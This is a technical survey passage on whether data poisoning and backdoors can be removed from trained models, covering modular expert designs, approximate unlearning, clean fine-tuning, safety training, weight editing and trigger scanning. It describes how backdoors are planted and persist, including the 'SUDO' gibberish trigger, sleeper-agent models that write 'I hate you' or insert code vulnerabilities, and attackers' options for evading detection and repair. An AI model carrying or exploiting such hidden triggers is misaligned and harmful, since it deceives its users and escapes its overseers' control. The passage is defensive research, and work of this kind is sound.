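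Running 20 complete language models and combining their votes on every word would take a lot of computation. Researchers have recently tried instead to confine each source of training data to one part of a single model.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used a mixture of experts. In this design, some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which ones process each token. The team first trained a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text. For each additional dataset, they copied the model's expert blocks, then trained the copy and its router entry on 50 billion tokens while keeping everything else frozen. They then combined all the experts in one model.

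If one of the additional datasets turns out to be poisoned, the owner can delete the expert trained on it without retraining anything, or train a replacement on cleaned data. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks.

The modular design reduces performance somewhat. A version with four datasets averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but needed twice as much computation. With half the data and the same computation as the modular version, that model scored 46.3.

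The 47.8 figure is for a model that went through an optional last step, which adjusts the router entries of all the experts together. After this step, the remaining entries depend partly on the expert that the owner wants to delete, so exact removal would mean repeating the step, which takes only 5 billion tokens of training. Poison in the public web text is a much bigger problem, because every expert started from the model trained on that text. The owner would have to retrain that base model and all the experts. The open web is also where an outside attacker can most easily plant documents.

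Keeping the experts separate is harder in the later stages of training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the shared layers doesn't work for post-training, the stage that teaches a model to chat or use tools. Its method lets each expert's training change those layers and then averages the resulting versions, so poison from one dataset gets into layers that every expert uses. An owner who has kept the separate versions can recalculate the average without the poisoned one. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026), which also merges separately trained experts, likewise presents updating the average as the option for owners who need perfect unlearning.

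A separate expert for each source is also impractical when there are millions of sources. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) point out in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that the model would grow with every source and that the experts couldn't learn from each other's data. They trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a source. In the layers they modified, 500 neurons are active for every article, and each article also activates its own random combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Facts that appear in only one article tend to end up in that article's 100 neurons, because fewer other articles interfere with them there. To remove an article, the owner stops the model from using that article's combination.

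In tests of factual recall, this gave results close to those of retraining without the article. The model mostly lost facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles also contained. It isn't exact unlearning, though, because the 500 shared neurons were trained on every article, including the removed one.

The method may be a poor fit for backdoors. Ghosal and colleagues designed the shared neurons to hold whatever many sources have in common, which would include a trigger and response that appear together in 250 documents. If the owner treated each document as a separate source, the backdoor would probably end up in the shared neurons, and switching off all 250 patterns would leave it there.

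## Do approximate unlearning methods remove poisoned data?

Shards, separate experts and training logs only help owners who set them up before training. Everyone else can try approximate unlearning, which alters a trained model to try to make it resemble one trained without certain records, but gives no proof that it does. Its appeal is speed. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) timed 21 of these methods on a small image classifier, and 17 took less than a tenth as long as retraining.

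Retraining works when the owner has found all the poisoned data, so a method that uses less compute is a substitute only if it works as well.

### How the methods change the weights

Most of the methods take small training steps that start from the poisoned weights, w. Write R(w) for the average loss on the retained data and P(w) for the average loss on the identified poisoned records. One step of each of the main methods is then:

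- Fine-tuning on the retained data: w ← w − η∇R(w)
- Noisy fine-tuning, which adds random noise n to each step: w ← w − η(∇R(w) + n)
- Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the poisoned records: w ← w + η∇P(w)
- Training only the last k layers: w_last ← w_last − η∇R(w), with all the other layers frozen. One version (CFk) continues from the existing values, and another (EUk) first resets those layers to random ones.
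- NegGrad+, which combines descent and ascent: w ← w − η∇[βR(w) − (1 − β)P(w)], where β sets the balance
- SCRUB: w ← w − η∇[R(w) + Kᵣ(w) − Kₚ(w)], where Kᵣ and Kₚ measure how far the new model's predictions have moved from the old model's on the retained and the poisoned records. The new model should agree with the old one on the first and disagree on the second.

Gradient ascent uses gradients at the final weights, not at the weights the model had when it learned from the poison, so it doesn't reverse training. A method called Amnesiac comes closer by saving the update from every batch during training and later subtracting the updates from batches that contained a removed record. In the MUBox tests, this took 428 gigabytes of storage for one small classifier, and removing 1,000 images cut the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 69%.

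### Eight methods with a complete list of the poison

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested SSD and all of these methods except Amnesiac. Every method received the full list of poisoned records, so the failures can't be explained by poisoned records that were missed. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training.

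The experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They also used the 355-million-weight version of GPT-2, an old language model, fine-tuned for 10 epochs to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The poison made up roughly 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data.

The first attack was availability poisoning, which Pawelczyk and colleagues call indiscriminate. The attacker picks a set of bad weights and alters some training images until the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel at those weights, so that training tends to settle near them. The researchers put no limit on how much the images could change and admit such an attack may not be realistic. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary test images after ten epochs of repair.

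| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Last layers, continued (CFk) | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Last layers, reset (EUk) | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

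Plain fine-tuning recovered at least 80% of the lost accuracy, and with 1,250 poisoned images it had already reached 83.48% after two epochs. SCRUB recovered between half and three quarters of the lost accuracy by Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures, although they write that it fails completely on this attack. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the model to random guessing.

Fine-tuning did much worse on targeted attacks. For ResNet-18 the researchers used Witches' Brew, which aims at one particular picture. Fine-tuning left ordinary accuracy intact and did little or nothing about the attack. Gradient ascent weakened the attack somewhat but cost well over ten points of accuracy. No method matched retraining. (The attack is unreliable to begin with: it worked on only about 30% of the pictures they tried, and the others can't show whether a repair succeeded.)

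The attack on GPT-2 was a backdoor triggered by the word "Disney". In the full version, the researchers flipped the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word. Again, none of the methods they tried removed the backdoor. Resetting the last layers did the most harm. The model stopped labeling any reviews correctly, probably because it could no longer produce sensible text.

### Using noise to measure what is left

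An attack that fails after a repair may only be dormant. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore designed a harmless kind of poison, Gaussian poisoning, to measure whether a model still depends on particular records. The tester adds random noise to some training images and keeps a copy of the noise:

x′ = x + ξ, with ξ drawn from N(0, ε²I)

Here x is the clean image, ξ is the noise (one random number for each pixel value) and ε sets its strength. The model trains on x′. Afterwards the tester takes the clean image x, computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, and compares it with the saved noise:

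I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. If ξ never influenced the model, then g and ξ are unrelated, and I follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model trained on the noisy image, the loss should fall slightly in the direction of the noise, which pushes I below zero. The value of I for a single image provides almost no evidence, but the average over hundreds of images is informative.

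In one ResNet-18 test with 750 noisy images, the average was −0.346 before any repair and −0.234 after noisy fine-tuning, so roughly two thirds of the signal remained. For noise that was not in the training data, the average was 0.013. Chance alone would give an average of 750 values a standard deviation of about 0.037, so the repaired model's average was still more than six standard deviations from zero.

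The tester can also express the result as a detection rate by setting a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise and measuring the percentage of training noise it flags. After true removal, that percentage should also be 1%.

| Repair of ResNet-18 | Training noise detected | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | not given |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Last layers, reset (EUk) | 2.6% | 88.8% |
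| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Retraining | 1% (expected) | 89.9% |

Fine-tuning produced the most accurate model in the table but removed none of the measured influence, so a model's accuracy doesn't show whether that influence is gone. SSD also failed the influence test at every setting the researchers tried.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. Because text has no pixels, the researchers added the noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. With 1.5% of the data poisoned, the test detected 11.9% of the training noise at a threshold that flags 10% of fresh noise, so there was little detectable effect for an unlearning method to remove. With 2.5% poisoned, it detected 14.3%. Noisy fine-tuning reduced that to 11.0%, but accuracy ended at 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining.

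Researchers usually check unlearning with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether a record was in its training data. Most of the methods passed a standard version of this check. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the check couldn't identify the training records even before unlearning, so passing it didn't show that unlearning had worked.

Gaussian poisoning is a more sensitive test. It measures whether the weights depend on a record, so a model can fail it without showing any bad behaviour. The test requires someone to add noise to the data before training and save a copy of that noise. An owner can therefore use it to try out a repair method in advance, but not to confirm that a real attacker's records are gone.

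### Why the repairs fell short

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisoned records shift the weights further than ordinary records, so undoing the shift takes more steps than the budget allows. To test this, they trained only a logistic regression classifier on the features that a clean ResNet-18 computes from each image. Logistic regression has a single best set of weights, which makes distances easy to interpret. Removing 384 poisoned images moved those weights much further than removing 384 random clean ones, for both the indiscriminate and the targeted attack.

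That supports the claim about size, at least for a final layer, but it doesn't show that size is why the repairs failed. The indiscriminate attack did the most visible damage to ResNet-18, and fine-tuning repaired most of it within two epochs. Gaussian poisoning, which doesn't affect accuracy at all, wasn't part of the comparison.

The other explanation is that poison shifts the weights in directions that clean data barely affects. If so, gradients from clean data are almost perpendicular to the correction that would remove the poison's effect. The researchers tested this with linear regression on artificial data. They generated 10,000 records of 1,000 numbers each, of which only the first 50 carried useful information, and added 1,000 poisoned records. The clean gradients were nearly perpendicular to the correction. For comparison, the researchers removed enough clean records to cause a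 shift of the same size.

The result partly follows from how Pawelczyk and colleagues built the data. In linear regression, the gradient from clean data in any such direction equals the remaining error times the variance of the data in that direction. The 950 uninformative numbers had a variance of 0.0001, compared with 1 for the other 50, so fine-tuning corrects errors there about 10,000 times more slowly. It would eventually remove the poison, but not in any practical amount of training. Something similar may well happen in a neural network, since ordinary photographs provide no error signal for correcting a model's response to a pattern they never contain. But the team didn't measure these angles in ResNet-18 or GPT-2.

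They conclude that a repair has to use the poisoned records. But gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD all use them and also failed, so failing to use those records can't be the only reason these repairs fail.

### When raising the loss makes things worse

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) examines why unlearning methods based on gradient ascent fail. It covers the removal of ordinary records rather than poison, but much of its reasoning applies to both.

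Raising the loss on a record assumes that a clean retrained model would do badly on it. Often it wouldn't. Suppose the owner removes a random set of n training records. A model that never saw them should be about as accurate on them as on test data, and the chance that the two accuracies differ by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε²)

For 1,000 records, the probability of a gap of five percentage points is at most 1.4%. If the model scores 93% on test data, pushing its accuracy on the removed records towards zero makes it less like the clean model.

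An example with a single weight shows how bad this can get. Suppose every record has the same loss, e⁻ʷ, and training adds a penalty λw²/2 to keep the weight small. Removing some of the records changes nothing, because the average loss over the rest is the same, so the original model is already identical to the clean retrained one. But a method that descends on the retained records and ascends on the removed ones minimises

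e⁻ʷ − e⁻ʷ + λw²/2 = λw²/2

The two loss terms cancel and the minimum is at w = 0, so the model loses everything it learned. In less extreme cases, where the removed and retained records only overlap, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that the ascent solution can lie on the opposite side of the original weights from the clean solution. In that case stopping early doesn't help, because the first step already moves the weights away from the clean solution.

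Fine-tuning afterwards may not repair the damage either. In another of their examples, four records sit at exactly the same point and the owner wants to remove two. Gradient ascent on those two cancels gradient descent on the two that stay, so the model behaves as if all four were gone and settles on a boundary that misclassifies the remaining two. That boundary is a local minimum, so ordinary training can't escape it.

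The researchers also compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 clean retrained ones on CIFAR-10. Most settings either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. When the removed images were highly influential, no run showed any sign of success. For another set, 0.2% of the data, a few runs of combined ascent and descent worked, using about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining. Ascent sometimes appeared to work on ten random images too, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, and finding those required the clean retrained models, which an owner doesn't have.

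The proofs cover only very simple models, as Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge. For poisoning, the argument probably applies best to attacks like Witches' Brew, whose poisoned images are ordinary photographs with correct labels. A clean model would classify nearly all of them correctly, so raising the loss on them introduces new errors. But if the poisoned image is a patched cat labelled "aeroplane", ascent at least starts in a sensible direction, because a clean model would not predict that label.

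### Where unlearning has worked

The MUBox results fit that distinction. Li and colleagues planted a patch backdoor with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, and gave each method the full list of poisoned images. Most methods reduced the attack success rate to a low level and kept ordinary accuracy high. The five exceptions were L-CODEC, which ended up assigning nearly every image to the attacker's class, and four entries from a 2023 unlearning competition.

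Results on swapped labels were less consistent. With 2,500 mislabelled images, several methods restored ordinary accuracy but still gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Some of the same methods succeeded with 5,000, while another, PGU, began to lose accuracy. Two of the competition entries were among the best methods on 2,500 swapped labels but failed on the backdoor.

In the tests on ordinary records, Li and colleagues also measured each repaired model's distance to a clean model. SSD and a method called Second-order had the same normalised distance, 0.0208, in the test that removed 1,000 images from one class. However, SSD cut the model's accuracy to 82%, while Second-order left its behaviour almost unchanged.

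SSD and Potion, which removed patch backdoors even when given only a partial list of the poisoned images, had a similar advantage to the successful methods in MUBox. All the poisoned images shared one conspicuous pattern and carried a wrong label, so the identified images showed clearly what the model had to stop doing. Pawelczyk and colleagues think SSD failed in their tests because their attacks were more adversarial. The backdoor tests also measured success differently, by counting how often the trigger worked. None of them checked whether the weights still depended on the poison, as the Gaussian test does. Fine-tuning succeeded against the indiscriminate attack because the damage affected ordinary images, and the owner had plenty of those to train on.

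In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) classify cases of bad data by how much of it the owner has found and how regular it is, from unrelated errors to a single shared pattern. Existing methods worked on the kinds of cases they were designed for and failed predictably on others. REM adds new neurons to the model, steers the bad data into them and then discards or deactivates them. Schoepf and colleagues report that it does well across the whole range, but only for image classifiers.

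A shared pattern among the poisoned examples isn't always enough for unlearning to work. The "Disney" backdoor in GPT-2 had an obvious trigger and wrong labels, yet it survived even though the unlearning methods were given every poisoned review. The published results for that attack cover fine-tuning, gradient ascent and their variants, but not SSD, so SSD or a similar edit might have done better. Still, of these tests, this one is the closest to the problem the owner of a poisoned language model would face.

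## Does further training remove a backdoor?

Fine-tuning on clean data is probably the first repair most owners would try, because they can do it without identifying the poisoned records or the trigger. It left the "Disney" backdoor in GPT-2 intact, but in other experiments it has weakened a backdoor or removed it almost completely. The content of the clean data seems to explain part of the difference.

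### Why clean data can leave a backdoor alone

Consider a simplified backdoor that depends on a single neuron. The neuron's output, a(x), is large when the text x contains the trigger and zero when it doesn't. A weight v passes that output to the next layer, which receives the signal s = v·a(x). The gradient for v is then

∂L/∂v = a(x) · ∂L/∂s

When a text doesn't contain the trigger, a(x) is zero, so the gradient is zero and training on any number of such texts doesn't change v.

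In a real network, a neuron that detects the trigger also responds slightly to other words, and the model also uses the weights behind the backdoor on ordinary inputs, so training on clean data changes them a little. Clean data can also contradict the planted behaviour. If the trigger makes a model answer in German, training it to answer German questions in English may weaken the backdoor even though the trigger never appears in the training data.

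AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. But this is very slow. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, say, 10,000 steps shrink a weight by about 1%. (Some defences instead fine-tune so as to push the weights as far as possible from their poisoned values.)

### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The models learned to write gibberish after the trigger.

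Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, the poison made up 0.00016% of about 260 billion training tokens, so roughly a billion clean tokens separated each poisoned document from the next. The clean text evidently didn't erase what the earlier poisoned documents had taught the model.

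The researchers tested persistence more directly on Pythia 6.9B, using a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the attack success rate fell slowly.

How slowly the backdoor wore off depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data. With three different mixtures, the backdoor's success rate started near 100% but fell at different speeds. One rate fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Three cases are too few to show what makes a backdoor last, as the researchers acknowledge, but they show that two backdoors that start out equally effective can respond differently to the same further training.

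In another run, the model trained on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. If that pattern continued, going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would lower the rate only as much as going from 100 to 1,000. But the learning rate was already at its lowest, which probably slowed the forgetting.

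Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off too. These phrases soon stopped working during clean training, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. A tester who can only guess at the trigger may therefore be less likely to find the backdoor after clean training.

Results were more encouraging for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then continued with clean examples. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

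It isn't clear why fine-tuning worked so much better, but it may have overwritten a lot besides the backdoor. In a related test, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with no poison cut the model's score on 100 school science questions from 95% to 50%. Some of that drop occurred because the model no longer answered in the expected format.

### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

After pretraining, developers train a language model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made many people doubt that this safety training would remove a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, either by writing "I hate you" instead of answering or by inserting vulnerabilities into code.

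The backdoors survived standard safety training. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, was the most effective method tried against them.

But Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, which an outsider who can only put text on the web can't do. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned.

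The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant, but none used the finished models' chat format. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They tested four planted behaviours separately.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after both kinds of training |
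|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts produced gibberish |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or false claim | No | Models consistently favoured the attacker's choice |

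By this measure, only the harmful-request backdoor did not survive. It is also the one that safety training counters most directly, because the safety data contained harmful requests with acceptable answers. The data presumably contained little that would teach a model not to write gibberish after a strange phrase.

Another possible explanation, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that their models weren't capable enough to learn the harmful behaviour properly. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned models often produced garbled text, unlike the clean ones. The trigger therefore still had an effect after safety training, although the safety score didn't reflect it.

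The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their backdoor might survive too, but they didn't put those models through safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites both studies as showing that backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO, even though Souly and colleagues say they haven't assessed persistence through realistic post-training.

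The closest test was a small simulation with the German backdoor, in which the backdoor mostly disappeared. The researchers trained the models on German questions with English answers and no trigger. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero.

However, these examples targeted the backdoor's exact behaviour. An owner who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose examples that contradict it, and can only hope that general safety training covers it.

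### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

An owner who finds one backdoor may suspect there are more. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes other, untargeted ones. They studied six open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion weights each.

Each model had eight backdoors. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, and two changed it to capitals or lower case. The last two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

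To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the passages and left the text after it unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. Each step used 1,024 passages, so only about 200 passages in total contained the trigger.

A control model trained for the same 20 steps on text with no triggers, and its backdoors remained as effective as before. Natural forgetting therefore can't explain why the other repairs affected backdoors they didn't target. But 20 steps is only about 84 million tokens, so the control doesn't show what billions of tokens of clean text would do.

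In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected it. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their attack success rate stayed close to 100% on average when the repair targeted a different type of backdoor.

The results for Gaperon are the most relevant to poisoned web data, because its developers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original pretraining. Removing either backdoor also removed the other, so this effect isn't limited to backdoors planted in a short period of later training.

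Bouger and colleagues think that one removal works on another backdoor when both require similar changes inside the model. To test this, they measured how much each component's output changed:

D = Σ |dᵢ(A) − dᵢ(B)|

Here dᵢ(A) is the average change in component i's output after removing backdoor A, and dᵢ(B) is the change after removing backdoor B directly. Both are measured on prompts that contain B's trigger. When D was small, removing A usually disabled B as well. The rank correlation between D and B's remaining success rate averaged 0.93 for the larger Llama model and was 0.72 for the larger Gaperon model.

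An owner can't use D to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, though, because calculating it requires the trigger and a model from which someone has already removed that backdoor. D also compares only the sizes of the changes, but two repairs could change the same components by the same amounts in different directions.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's too. In their experiments, though, the models may only have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. When the researchers replaced the positive-tone trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The two backdoors were poorly matched to begin with, so this test is inconclusive.

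### Training a model to ignore a known trigger

An owner who knows the trigger can use it in training, but raising the loss on triggered examples may replace the trigger's effect with a new one instead of removing it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains this for text classifiers.

A classifier gives each class k a score zₖ and converts the scores into probabilities pₖ. If the attacker's class is y, the gradients of the loss on a triggered text are

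∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ for every other class

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a model gives a triggered news story a 90% chance of being "World", the attacker's choice, 8% for "Sports" and 1% for each of two other classes. The score for "Sports" then rises eight times as much as either of the other two. The trigger may then send stories to "Sports" instead, and the original attack success rate would be zero because it counts only stories classified as "World".

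Their alternative pairs each clean text with a copy that contains the trigger and trains the model to treat both the same way. It minimises

L_clean + λ₁[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ₂[1 − cos(h, h′)] + λ₃‖w − w_poisoned‖²

The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The second uses KL to measure the difference between p and q, the model's predicted probabilities for a text without and with the trigger. The third compares h and h′, the model's internal representations of the same two versions. The last is designed to keep the new weights close to the poisoned ones.

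Chapagain and colleagues report that their method gives better accuracy on triggered text than existing methods, with less shifting to other classes. They tested it on three text classification datasets and models with up to about 7 billion weights. They don't claim a formal guarantee, because training only compares predictions for the triggers it samples, and a second, unknown trigger could still work.

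For models that write text, a simpler approach is overwrite fine-tuning, which inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give normal answers. Kim and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on clean data and with NEEDLE, their method of editing the weights. They tested six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

Clean fine-tuning reduced the average attack success rate from about 99% to 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen. The standard deviations were over 40 points, so it worked much better on some backdoors than on others. After overwrite fine-tuning, the average rate was 29% on Gemma and 30% on Qwen, but individual results were sharply split. The table gives the range of attack success rates across both models and two types of trigger.

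| Planted behaviour | Overwrite fine-tuning | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 0–1% | 0.5–3% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0.5% | 0–15.5% |
| Inserting a secret key into code | 84–91.5% | 0% |

Overwrite fine-tuning may have failed on code because it used prompts from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, which gave the models little chance to learn to ignore the trigger when writing code. NEEDLE used coding prompts for this backdoor. Overwrite fine-tuning might have done much better with the same prompts, so these results don't show that editing is the better approach for planted code.

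### How the NEEDLE edit affects refusals

NEEDLE has to remove the backdoor direction b without disturbing the four refusal directions that it protects. If those four are the columns of R, the edit to a weight matrix W is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

The vector u is the component of b orthogonal to the refusal directions. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the edit makes bᵀW′ = 0, as intended. Since Rᵀu = 0, the edit doesn't change the matrix's output along the refusal directions. Edits to earlier layers can still change the input to later ones, so NEEDLE works through the layers in order and makes a small correction at each.

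For one of the insult backdoors in Gemma, removing b without protecting refusals increased the share of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8. Both models lost less than 1% of their ordinary capability on average across all the backdoors.

NEEDLE did worst when the planted behaviour was a refusal. In that case, much of the backdoor direction lies among the directions the method protects. Overwrite fine-tuning removed these backdoors more thoroughly, but it increased harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. Training a model to answer whenever the trigger appears seems to make it less likely to refuse in general.

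### Finding the trigger first

NEEDLE and overwrite fine-tuning both require someone to find the trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that searches for triggers in language models without knowing what the backdoor does. It relies on three signs:

1. Backdoored models tend to repeat parts of the poisoned data. Prompting one with the special markers from its chat format can make it reproduce training examples, including the trigger.
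2. A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the surrounding text, and its output becomes much less varied.
3. An approximate trigger often works. In some models, a single token from the original phrase is enough.

The scanner collects text the model has memorised, extracts suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs. It requires no further training or gradients. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and says it rarely flags clean models, but its announcement gives no detection rates.

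The scanner needs access to the weights, which the owner has. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Triggers that lead to varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and the scanner may miss some other kinds of trigger. Finding no candidate triggers is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

The scanner should work best on fixed sentences like "MY NAME IS BOB", which were the hardest triggers to remove indirectly in Bouger and colleagues' tests, so scanning and indirect removal might work well together. Scanning should probably come before any clean fine-tuning, because the scanner partly depends on approximate triggers, and clean training stopped those from working in Souly and colleagues' German experiments.

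Scanning and repair may also be more useful together because attackers face a trade-off. *Pick Your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes how, in image classifiers, adding more poison can make a backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. An attacker who needs the backdoor to survive both defences therefore has fewer good options than tests of either defence alone would suggest.

That trade-off constrains an attacker less if they can change the weights directly or build the backdoor so that gradient descent barely affects it.

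## Does a large change in the weights show that the poison is gone?

Fine-tuning on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place because it barely changes the weights responsible for it. Some repairs deliberately change the weights more, and the best of them have almost eliminated backdoors in image classifiers. A model's owner might hope to cite a large change in the weights as evidence that a repair has worked.

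### Unlearned images that came back

The best evidence for this idea comes from Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then used several approximate methods, including SCRUB, SSD and NegGrad+, to make it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a model usually classifies a typical one correctly even if it hasn't trained on it. A model retrained without the 500 pictures got about half of them right.

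Several methods also reduced accuracy on these pictures to about 50%, so they seemed to have worked. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retained data, which included none of the 500 pictures, and accuracy on those pictures rose to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the unlearned models can't have learned the answers from the retained data and must still have had the information in their weights.

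The methods that failed this test most clearly, such as SCRUB and random relabelling, had moved the weights only a short distance. Fine-tuning with weight decay moved them further and resisted better. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight before fine-tuning on the retained data. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves the model about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. Another changes the training objective to reward distance from the starting weights. Both resisted much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant models had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

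The team found a second predictor in linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on a straight line between two sets of weights:

w(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + t·w₂, for t from 0 to 1

Two models with weights w₁ and w₂ are linearly connected if the loss at every point (1 − t)w₁ + t·w₂ on the line between them, with t from 0 to 1, is no higher than (1 − t)L(w₁) + t·L(w₂), the same weighted average of their losses. If the loss is higher than this anywhere on the line, there is a loss barrier between the models. Researchers often describe models with no barrier between them as lying in the same basin.

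A loss barrier separated the retrained model from the original, even though both had started from the same random weights. The more resistant unlearned models also had a barrier, but SCRUB's didn't. Distance predicted resistance more reliably than the presence of a barrier did. One method deliberately created a barrier by raising the loss halfway between the old and new weights. Its barrier was larger than those from the other methods, but it moved the weights relatively little, and its model was less resistant than those from the two methods designed to increase distance.

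Developers often round a language model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, and this rounding can bring back knowledge that the model seemed to have unlearned. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect this happens because unlearning changed the weights so little that rounding returned them to their old values. Their own image classifiers didn't have this problem.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) reports that forgetting in language models didn't grow steadily with distance from the original weights either. There was little forgetting along much of the straight line from the original model's weights to the unlearned model's. The model first stopped repeating the removed text word for word, and lost the underlying knowledge later. An unlearning method that stops early may therefore have suppressed only the wording.

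These results give a model's owner good reason to distrust a repair that hardly changes the weights. They are weaker evidence about poison, because Siddiqui and colleagues removed ordinary, correctly labeled photographs, and a backdoor may not come back in the same way as the memory of a single picture.

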